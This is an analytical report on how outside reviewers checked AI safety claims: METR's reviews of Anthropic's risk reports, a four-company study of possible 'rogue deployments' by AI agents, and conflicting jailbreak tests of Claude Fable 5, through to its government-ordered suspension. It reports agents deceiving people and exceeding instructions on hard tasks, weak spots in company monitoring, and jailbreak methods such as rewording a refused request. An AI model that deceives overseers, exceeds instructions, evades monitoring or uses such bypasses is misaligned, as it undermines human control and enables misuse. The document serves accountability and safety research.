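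METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. It expected Anthropic to revise the report in response, which made it hard to choose which text to review. If METR reviewed the old text, it would criticise errors that Anthropic was about to correct, but if it reviewed the new text, readers wouldn't learn that Anthropic had made them. On 27 April, METR sent Anthropic a separate version of the review for each text, and it later published both. METR recommends the original version, which covers the report as METR first received it.

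The original and updated reviews differ mainly on the survey. Anthropic had written that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence, it told METR that one of the five people it had contacted again never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR pointed out that an accurate summary would list 15 people who put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one who had not directly answered. METR listed this as a significant issue with the presentation of the evidence in its original review, but dropped it from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer.

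METR also removed a minor issue. Anthropic had asked staff about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, but left that word out of its report. The omission slightly overstated the result, because a model that falls short with modest improvements might succeed with larger ones.

The public system card for Opus 4.6 showed that five people had first answered differently. The missing answer was not public, and METR knew of it only because Anthropic had shared details of the follow-ups. The correction narrowed Anthropic's claim about the survey but left its risk rating unchanged. METR's larger objections to the survey and the reasoning appear in both versions of its review. METR finished the updated review before Anthropic published the revised report, and promised another version if differences in the final text affected its opinion.

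### How the procedure developed

METR first reviewed an Anthropic risk argument in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would take harmful actions on their own. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and METR's review.

| Subject of METR's review | Start | Publication | Versions | Issues METR dropped after revisions | Anthropic's control over the text |
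|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | One | Total fell from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9 | Checked it before publication and changed nothing |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | Two | 2 significant and 6 minor | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor issue |
| Automated research section | 6 March 2026 | 8 May 2026 | Two | 1 significant and 1 minor | Could redact or veto; no redactions |

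For the pilot, METR reviewed only the last draft and gave the earlier number of issues in a footnote. Readers could tell that Anthropic had improved the report, but they couldn't tell everything that had been wrong with it. For Opus 4.6, METR listed every issue it had removed and explained why it had removed them. METR again published its review before Anthropic had updated the public report, and told readers which revised draft it had seen (METR, 2026).

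METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes two checks that the later reviews do not mention. METR gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny with brief explanations. One assumption was that Anthropic had shared everything researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities could be. METR also obtained permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

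The checklist led Anthropic to correct an error it had missed. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

In the Opus 4.6 case, METR also assessed the five passages that Anthropic had removed from its public report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. METR thought that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage, and that one of the stated reasons for redaction was incomplete.

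### The four-company exercise

A reviewer of a risk report mostly works within the company's own account of the risk. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR tried a broader approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It set its own question and assessed AI agents that the companies used internally, whether or not they planned to release the underlying models.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what its models could do, how fast they were improving, and how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four.

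METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It looked at whether they had the ability to do so, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence:

- Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that success was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and stealth.
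- On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the work or seem to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.
- The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher who tested Anthropic's internal monitoring from inside the company also found weaknesses.

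METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined attempt to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its conclusion about these limits applies only to early 2026.

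METR did not need the companies' approval for the public report. It sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response to their comments. The report opens with a redaction statement, in which METR says the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

That statement depended on METR's judgment of what was important. Companies had also removed some interesting supporting details, and METR did not flag each removal. It acknowledged that it had seldom contested redactions and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It had also left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant. METR said it made these choices partly because it needed good working relationships. The report is therefore better evidence about the four companies as a group than about which was safest.

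Before approving the use of its non-public information, any company could also leave the exercise without public notice. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

### Dependence on the company

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from such work if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants.

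METR answers that donations fund its work and that it discloses any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. It also accepts free access to models from the companies it assesses. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which should help with staffing. But funding doesn't give METR the right to see a company's internal documents, so Gyges's point about authority still holds.

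Anthropic's right to veto the two reviews in early 2026 is the clearest example. A reviewer who fears a veto may soften a criticism, and the public might never hear of a review that a company had blocked. Anthropic reduced the risk of a review being blocked unnoticed by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. If no review had appeared, people could have asked why. The companies in the four-company exercise could leave without raising that question.

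Redaction statements indicate whether a company removed evidence that the reviewer had seen, but they cannot cover evidence that the company never supplied. METR's published process notes help with this by listing the documents it received, the questions it asked and some of the answers it had to take on trust. In the pilot, for example, METR disclosed that it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had effectively gone into newer models.

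The assurance checklist is a stronger protection, because a company that wanted to hide something important would have to give a false answer instead of staying silent. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. Neither measure would stop a company determined to deceive a reviewer, but both would increase the number of people who could expose the deception.

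A redaction statement is least useful when a company removes most of the important evidence. Anthropic did this with METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

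On the same day, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which again assesses Anthropic's case on automated research, this time in the August 2026 risk report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive other internal data, far more than in the spring. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues had reviewed another section of the August report using only Anthropic's internal version of the text, and described their review as "relatively lightweight".

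## Claude Fable 5: different testers, different counts

METR needed Anthropic's permission and documents to review a claim about overall risk, but anyone with an account could test the claim that Fable 5's safeguards resist misuse. Several groups did so after Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. By the end of the month, published results ranged from no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of attacks to 702 confirmed harmful answers. Nearly all of these results can be true at once, because the testers attacked different versions of the system, asked for different kinds of harmful answers and defined success differently.

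### Anthropic's claim

Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes Fable 5 as having been made "safe for general use". In support, Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". Outside red-teaming organisations had also found none "on long-form agentic tasks so far", although AISI had made progress towards one. Because the outside organisations' result covers only long tasks, it does not rule out jailbreaks that only get single answers.

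A footnote defines a universal jailbreak as "any prompt, script, or harness" that lets a user interact with a model "as if its safeguards were not present". A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent. Anthropic contrasts this with minor jailbreaks, which work only in very limited contexts or need extra effort for each new situation. In the system card, Anthropic (2026) used a looser definition for hacking, under which a universal jailbreak unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. It also predicted that the classifiers would "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", which testers could check.

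Later versions of the claim omitted its qualifications. ITPro quoted Anthropic as saying that outside organisations "also failed to find universal jailbreaks", without the limit to long tasks or the remark about AISI. When Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June, Quartz (2026) reported the company's statement that the US government, AISI and other testers had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of red-teaming. That may be accurate by Anthropic's definition, but it omits the fact that AISI had already made partial progress towards one.

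### Tests before release

Anthropic wrote realistic hacking tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw or building ransomware, and chose ones that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. The tasks were therefore within Fable 5's ability, so if it failed one, its safeguards had probably stopped it.

An automated attacker, built on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, tried to get each target model to complete the shorter tasks. It had up to 400 turns per attempt and could return to an earlier point when it was blocked. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, each with its default safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't consider that 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and also useful for defence.

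ExploitBench, a separate capability test, shows how the safeguards respond when nobody is trying to evade them. The model has to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but after an average of 27 turns, so the model could do some work before the system stopped it.

The 1,000 hours in the launch post come from the public half of a bounty that Anthropic runs with Gray Swan. Entrants made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, not Fable 5. The classifier was the same, but Anthropic had to train a separate probe for Opus 4.8. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, though two entrants found methods that each worked on one of the simpler tasks. In the private half, invited attackers made 2,000 submissions against Fable 5, and none succeeded.

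Entrants worked under restrictions that a real attacker would not face. They had no access to the API, the interface that lets software send requests, so they could not automate their attacks on a large scale. After a block, they could not return to an earlier point in the conversation, although Anthropic's own automated attacker could. Anthropic acknowledges that identity checks and a short schedule kept the number of attempts on Fable 5 low.

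Three outside firms attacked the same kinds of task, mostly on the protected Opus 4.8:

- Trajectory Labs found one method that got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It had developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It also solved several simpler tasks, but with methods that didn't carry over to others. About five more days with AISI's automated attack from February produced some single answers and no universal jailbreak.
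- 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task and failed.
- ALICE found that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but could not complete any of the tasks.

Another partner, which Anthropic does not name, tested the launch version of the cyber safeguards with single requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, whether the partner asked directly or used any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The partner rated the safeguards as more robust than those of any other model it had tested. Without the partner's name and the number of requests, outsiders can't judge how independent the partner was or how strong the evidence is.

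Anthropic's results for harm in general were less striking. The company tested Fable 5 with harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, without jailbreaks. It classed 96.94% of the responses as harmless through the API and 98.51% on Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own instructions. Opus 4.8 did slightly better on both measures. Fable 5's new safeguards cover hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and frontier AI development, so they were unlikely to change its answers on subjects such as hate speech.

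### What AISI had found by launch day

According to the interim findings in the system card, AISI's red-teamers developed a jailbreak within a few hours that got the model to answer single questions about offensive tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it to agentic work, where it sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get the model to complete a long task, and were still modifying the attack when Fable 5 came out.

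The launch post mentions only "progress towards" a universal jailbreak, which is correct but leaves out that the attack already worked on single questions. CNAS overstates the result. It reports that AISI extended the jailbreak to agentic workflows within days, but leaves out that AISI could not complete long tasks reliably. CNAS also places the result directly after AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, although AISI had warned that its time on Fable 5 was not comparable with its tests of other models. AISI had only a short time to test Fable 5 and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks.

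Anthropic's prediction that the classifiers would last several days had a mixed result. They held for roughly two days against an attempt to get complete long attacks from the model, but only for hours against single questions. Anthropic had not specified which kind of test its prediction covered. Long tasks matter more to an attacker who wants the model to carry out an intrusion, while a skilled hacker might need only a few good answers.

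CAISI also tested the safeguards. Anthropic reported on 30 June that CAISI's researchers considered both the launch version and its replacement "extraordinarily strong", but gave no figures.

### Pliny's claim and Anthropic's reply

According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the hacker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful information from Fable 5 on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published the model's alleged system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives it.

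Anthropic answered that the post did not show a jailbreak of its safety systems. It told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. According to Anthropic, Pliny had instead gotten past the model's own conversational refusals, a weakness nearly all language models share, while the separate classifiers stayed in place. The company added that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere. It said a wider review of recent use had found no successful bypass that produced dangerous content.

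The point about origin is plausible. Opus 4.8 answers many of the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, so a user who overlooked the notice could easily credit Fable 5 with the weaker model's answer. The leaked prompt is also poor evidence of danger. Anthropic later listed such leaks as out of scope for its safeguards and pointed out that it publishes its system prompts anyway.

Anthropic's definition of a true jailbreak is harder to accept. Its launch post had recognised minor jailbreaks, and by 30 June Anthropic was describing the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far as minor. By that usage, Pliny may well have found a jailbreak, though not one that refutes the launch claim. Anthropic also required "meaningful" help, which changes the question from whether the safeguards failed to how useful the answers were. Screenshots can't establish that, and Anthropic was judging it for itself.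 Pliny has a reputation for breaking new models quickly and gains from announcing another success.

### Eleven known jailbreaks

0DIN runs a bug bounty for generative AI, catalogues the jailbreaks researchers report, and tests each new model against them. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 of these jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7.

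The fall from 130 to 11 is large and fits the trend in Anthropic's automated tests. But Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, the subjects of the requests or the standard for deciding that a jailbreak worked. Eleven successes out of 150 would be a very different result from 11 out of 10,000. Hall also calls 11 a minimum because Anthropic suspended access before testing ended. If 0DIN never ran part of the catalogue against Fable 5, the comparison with the earlier models exaggerates the improvement.

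0DIN has a commercial reason to publish such counts, since it sells a scanner that tests models against known jailbreaks, which Hall's post advertises. Even so, Hall credits Anthropic with a "genuinely low number". The post is less reliable on the suspension, which Hall blames on Pliny's jailbreak but Anthropic traces to a report by Amazon researchers.

### The Italian institute's study

Franco (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran a much larger test in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The categories include cybersecurity and child safety, but also insults, copyright infringement, and bad medical or financial advice. There is no separate category for chemical or biological weapons. Franco's laboratory develops HackAgent, the open-source tool that ran the attacks, so the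 study also advertises the laboratory's work.

An attacker model without safety training tried four families of attack. Tree search and iterative refinement are adaptive, meaning the attacker revises its prompts in response to the target's answers. In persuasion, the attacker makes a single attempt with no feedback. The fourth family, which disguises requests with fixed templates, produced only 17 confirmed successes in 46,956 attempts on Fable 5. Iterative refinement succeeded in 4.7% of attempts, but a software fault stopped that test after 27 of the 55 subcategories.

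Franco first tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and added the newer Fable 5.1 some months later. Franco ran only two attack families, tree search and persuasion, in full against all three models, so the fairest comparison uses those two, with 15,652 attempts per model.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, confirmed successes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion, confirmed successes | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
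| Both combined (matched rate) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5's matched rate of 2.72% is less than half that of Opus 4.8, but under tree search almost all of the advantage comes from empty responses. When Fable 5 did answer, tree search succeeded about as often as it did against Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5 mostly refused more often and was not much harder to break once it engaged. This distinction is the right one for researchers who want to know what the model has learned, but it matters less to the public, because a blocked request does no harm regardless of what blocked it.

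Anthropic's classifiers probably caused some of the empty responses, since a blocked request through the API returns no answer by default. Cybersecurity makes up less than a tenth of Franco's requests, so the cyber classifier alone can't account for the 44% of attempts that went unanswered. But it probably helps explain the cybersecurity results, where tree search and persuasion together got only four confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5, a rate of 0.28%, compared with 9.24% for Opus 4.8.

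Fable 5 failed mostly in other areas. Its worst subcategory was misinformation, at 21.7%, and tree search succeeded on 10.2% of child-safety requests. Anthropic had reported a perfect score for Fable 5 on single child-safety requests, but that test used no jailbreak. In Anthropic's longer simulated conversations, Fable 5 behaved appropriately 88% of the time through the API, so the company's own results already suggested a weakness under pressure.

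The comparison with Fable 5.1 needs more caution because Franco used a newer attacker model against it, and a stronger attacker would raise the success rate even if the target had not changed. Franco argues that this can't explain the whole difference, partly because Fable 5.1 did better than its predecessor on child safety under tree search. Franco also argues that the gap under tree search disappears once empty responses are excluded, but the study's own figures, 9.74% and 12.07%, contradict this. The rise under persuasion, from 0.42% to 7.63%, is too large to dismiss, though its exact size is uncertain. It suggests that a test of one version is a poor guide to the next, even when the version number changes only from 5 to 5.1.

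Franco concludes that even the best models remain "reliably breakable" and warns that, with millions of interactions a day, such rates mean a steady stream of harmful output. But the rates are for deliberate attacks, and most users are not attacking the model. Estimating the number of harmful answers in real use would require knowing how many people attack the model, how persistent they are and how soon Anthropic notices them. Account monitoring, which Franco did not model, would reduce the number further.

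### How five judges replaced three

No person could read hundreds of thousands of answers, so Franco used AI models to decide which attacks had succeeded. During each attack, a scoring model rated the answers to guide the search. Such models tend to score answers too high, because they give credit to an answer that starts out compliant even if the rest is harmless. A panel of five models from different companies (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra Pro, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8 Max) then judged every apparent success. An attack counted only if at least four rated the answer harmful.

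For Fable 5, the panel rejected about 40% of the first-pass successes from tree search, 46% from persuasion and 70% from iterative refinement. Across all the tests Franco lists, it rejected between 6% and 85%. The 6% came from tree search against Fable 5.1, where the attacker model did the first scoring itself. A tester who relied on a single scorer could have overstated the success rate slightly in one test and by a factor of six in another.

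The judges varied widely in strictness. GPT-6 Astra Pro called 66.5% of the apparent successes harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash called only 20% harmful. When Gemini voted no, a success counted only if the other four judges all voted yes. Fable 5's matched rate depends heavily on the threshold. It would be 4.45% if one vote were enough and 0.82% if all five were required. Fable 5 has the lowest rate of the three models at every threshold, so its rank is more reliable than any of the percentages. The order of the other two depends on the threshold, with Opus 4.8 looking weaker than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes are enough.

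In the June 2026 version of Franco's study, the panel of three judges decided by majority. Franco later found that one judge had confirmed 99% to 100% of the answers it reviewed, so in practice an attack needed only one other judge's vote.

| | June panel | Later panel |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Qwen3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 | Five newer models from five companies |
| Votes needed | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
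| Fable 5, tree search | 477 | 393 |
| Fable 5, iterative refinement | 162 | 177 |
| Fable 5, persuasion | 42 | 33 |
| Fable 5, fixed templates | 21 | 17 |
| Fable 5, all confirmed successes | 702 | 620 |
| Opus 4.8, all confirmed successes | 1,620 | 1,315 |
| Fable 5, matched rate | 3.32% | 2.72% |

The new panel reduced the total for Fable 5 by 12% and for Opus 4.8 by 19%. But the count for iterative refinement against Fable 5 rose, even though the new rule required more votes. The new judges evidently accepted some answers that the old ones had rejected, so a higher threshold does not guarantee a lower count when the judges also change.

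No panel can recover successes that the first scorer missed, because those answers never reach it. People also haven't checked the verdicts on a large scale. Franco read a random sample of unanimous verdicts on Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth of the answers began like refusals but went on to supply what the attacker wanted. The judges were right to count these as successes, but anyone who read only the opening lines would have marked the verdicts as errors.

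Anthropic's bounty avoided much of this difficulty by asking attackers to get the model to complete a hacking task. It is easier to verify whether an exploit works than whether an essay is harmful. But such a test does not count partial help, which may be all a skilled attacker needs.

### Which results conflict

The table lists the results for Fable 5 and its safeguards by what each tester attacked and counted.

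| Tester | Target | Harms covered | Success means | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated attacker | Fable 5 | Short hacking tasks | Task completed | Task set, size not published | 5% |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Hacking tasks | Task completed, or most tasks for a universal jailbreak | About 100,000 attempts | 2 single-task, 0 universal |
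| Private bounty | Fable 5 | Hacking tasks | Same as the public bounty | 2,000 submissions | 0 |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5, launch safeguards | Single hacking requests | Model complies | Number of requests not published; 30 known jailbreaks | 0% |
| AISI | Fable 5, launch safeguards | Hacking questions and agentic tasks | Harmful answers or actions | A few hours, then about two days | Single answers; long tasks only in part |
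| Anthropic, no jailbreak | Fable 5 through the API | 16 policy areas | Answer helps with the harm | Number of requests not published | About 3% |
| Pliny | Public Fable 5; Anthropic disputes some outputs | Hacking, chemistry, explosives, manipulation | Useful information on a sensitive topic | None | Screenshots |
| 0DIN | Public Fable 5 | Not published | Known jailbreak works, standard not published | Catalogue, size not published | 11 jailbreaks |
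| Italian institute | Fable 5 through the API | Ten categories | Four of five judges say harmful | 15,652 attempts | 2.72% |

Franco's hundreds of harmful answers are consistent with the absence of a universal jailbreak, because the attacker could write a new prompt for every request and Franco did not test whether a prompt that worked on one request would work on others. Most of the successes also concerned subjects outside Fable 5's special safeguards. For example, fraud and scams fall into one of Franco's categories, but Anthropic's cyber classifiers are meant to cover them only when they involve malware or some other cyber element. Franco's result supports Anthropic's cyber claim in the one category that clearly matches it.

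Anthropic found that Fable 5 gave harmful answers to about 3% of plain requests, while Franco's attacks on it succeeded in 2.72% of attempts. The two teams used different requests and different standards of harm, so neither figure can serve as a baseline for the other, and the lower rate under attack is not evidence that attacks make the model safer.

The results from AISI and the unnamed partner seem to conflict more directly, since both tested the launch safeguards with single hacking questions. The partner used public jailbreaks, which Anthropic could have trained its classifiers to recognise, while AISI developed its own. Together the results suggest that Fable 5 resisted public jailbreaks very well and new ones developed by experts much less well. 0DIN's 11 successes with known jailbreaks would contradict the partner's count of zero only if they involved hacking requests, and Hall does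 not say whether they did.

Davies has described this general pattern, in which a model can look robust in its system card while people post toxic outputs on the day of release, because models are much easier to jailbreak for some requests than for others. Developers protect most strongly against a few severe dangers, and members of the public often try other requests.

Two disagreements remain after allowing for definitions, one of them about AISI's jailbreak. If a jailbreak can count as universal by working on single questions, AISI may have found one, or come close, before launch day, and Anthropic's statement of 12 June was too strong. If a universal jailbreak must work on complete long tasks, the statement was correct when Anthropic made it. AISI did not call its interim attack universal, but its published summary does not give the share of questions on which the attack worked.

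The dispute with Pliny is partly about whether Fable 5 or another model wrote the disputed outputs. Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, so it could look for the original conversations, but outsiders had only Pliny's screenshots and Anthropic's statements.

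## Claude Fable 5: the dispute over Amazon's report

Anthropic answered Pliny's screenshots with a press statement, but a report by Amazon researchers had far larger consequences. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government restricted the model, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone until 1 July. The two sides broadly agreed on what the researchers had got the model to do, but disagreed about how dangerous that was and whether Anthropic should have withdrawn the model while the danger was being assessed.

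### From the report to the order

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June to share its researchers' report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon would not confirm that it had tested the model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, could not establish whether the company had acted on its own, though an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's opinion of the model.

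Accounts of the next day differ. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the model down and did not explain the threat. According to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, which summarises Politico's reporting, Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment. Most of these accounts are compatible, because officials who wanted the model offline that afternoon would have taken a request for more time as a refusal.

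Shortly before 5:30 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government had never before used export controls to stop a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

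The legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries but applied it to every foreign national. The essay also questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as exporting the model, since the user never receives its weights or source code.

### What the researchers did

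Few outsiders have read Amazon's report. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris to review it. She runs the security company Luta Security, sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and previously worked at Microsoft. She also helped negotiate exemptions for defensive work in international export rules on hacking software.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether a repair works. Moussouris says in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) that such scripts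 could be developed into proof-of-concept code, which shows that an attacker can exploit a flaw. She adds that the report discussed no new flaws in real software.

Moussouris concluded that the model had done what defenders need it to do. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the repairs, and the output that helps them do this can also help an attacker. She therefore argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse at defence.

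She is well qualified to judge whether the requests resembled ordinary defensive work. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her reading leaves open whether a safeguard failed. Fable 5 had refused a request and then did much of the same work when the researchers reworded it. Anthropic later acknowledged that its classifiers were supposed to block this behaviour, but considered it unlikely to be dangerous.

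On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, quotes their view that Anthropic's models are good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". According to Moussouris, the signatories had not read Amazon's report. Their letter is good evidence of how defenders use these models, but it is not evidence of how serious Amazon's finding was.

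### The case for restricting the model

Officials could start from Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so its public release was safe only if its safeguards worked. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* argued that if people could easily get past those safeguards, Fable 5 might pose risks that would prompt governments to intervene if they came from another technology.

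The warning also came from a credible source, which Sacks described as a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from a shutdown, although it also builds competing models. Officials had a second opinion from the National Security Agency (NSA). According to 张's *白宫向Anthropic摊牌*, a Chinese-language summary of press reports, the NSA concluded that users could get past the safeguards that restrict Mythos's abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

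There was also a technical reason for caution, whether or not officials considered it. The researchers had tried their method on known or planted flaws. Such a test can show that a safeguard lets a request through, but not what the model would find in more difficult code once the safeguard is bypassed. AISI had already extended its own jailbreak from single questions to parts of longer attacks, so this limited bypass might well have been extended too. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

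Other parts of the government's case are harder to assess. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the method, but Semafor could not find out what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with it. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he said this kind of assessment takes place elsewhere in the department and pointed to CAISI. Without the evaluation, outsiders can't tell what the government knew beyond Amazon's report.

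### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied on the evening of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which described the bypass as narrow. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, already known flaws, and it found that other public models could discover them without any bypass. It had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks were likely. It planned to keep jailbreaks narrow or make them expensive to develop, and to use monitoring and stored customer data to catch people who used them.

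Anthropic argued that recalling a model for every narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry. The record of other models supports this. In April, AISI had found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards, a more serious kind of flaw, and the government did not restrict that model. An administration official told Axios that other models do not pose the same threat because they fall short of Mythos. That is a reason to hold Fable 5 to a stricter standard only if a bypass gives access to the abilities that set Mythos apart.

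Anthropic also objected to the procedure. A source close to the company said it had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection. Another told Reuters that the government had worked with Anthropic on testing Fable 5 and approved its release. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the process to be transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts. It had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

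Anthropic's first statement mentioned only flaws that the model had identified. On 30 June, the company reported that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block, which includes exploit development. Anthropic classes fixing simple flaws as harmless, and finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk. Amazon's researchers had therefore obtained output from three categories, which helps explain why one side saw routine work and the other saw a breach.

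### Could Anthropic rule out every bypass?

On 18 June, officials told reporters that Anthropic would have to fix the flaw before it could release Fable 5 again, and should stop arguing that the government had exaggerated the risk. According to 张, CAISI and the NSA said they did not have enough staff to track every possible jailbreak of every model. They wanted Anthropic to test all its frontier models continuously, find the jailbreaks itself and report them.

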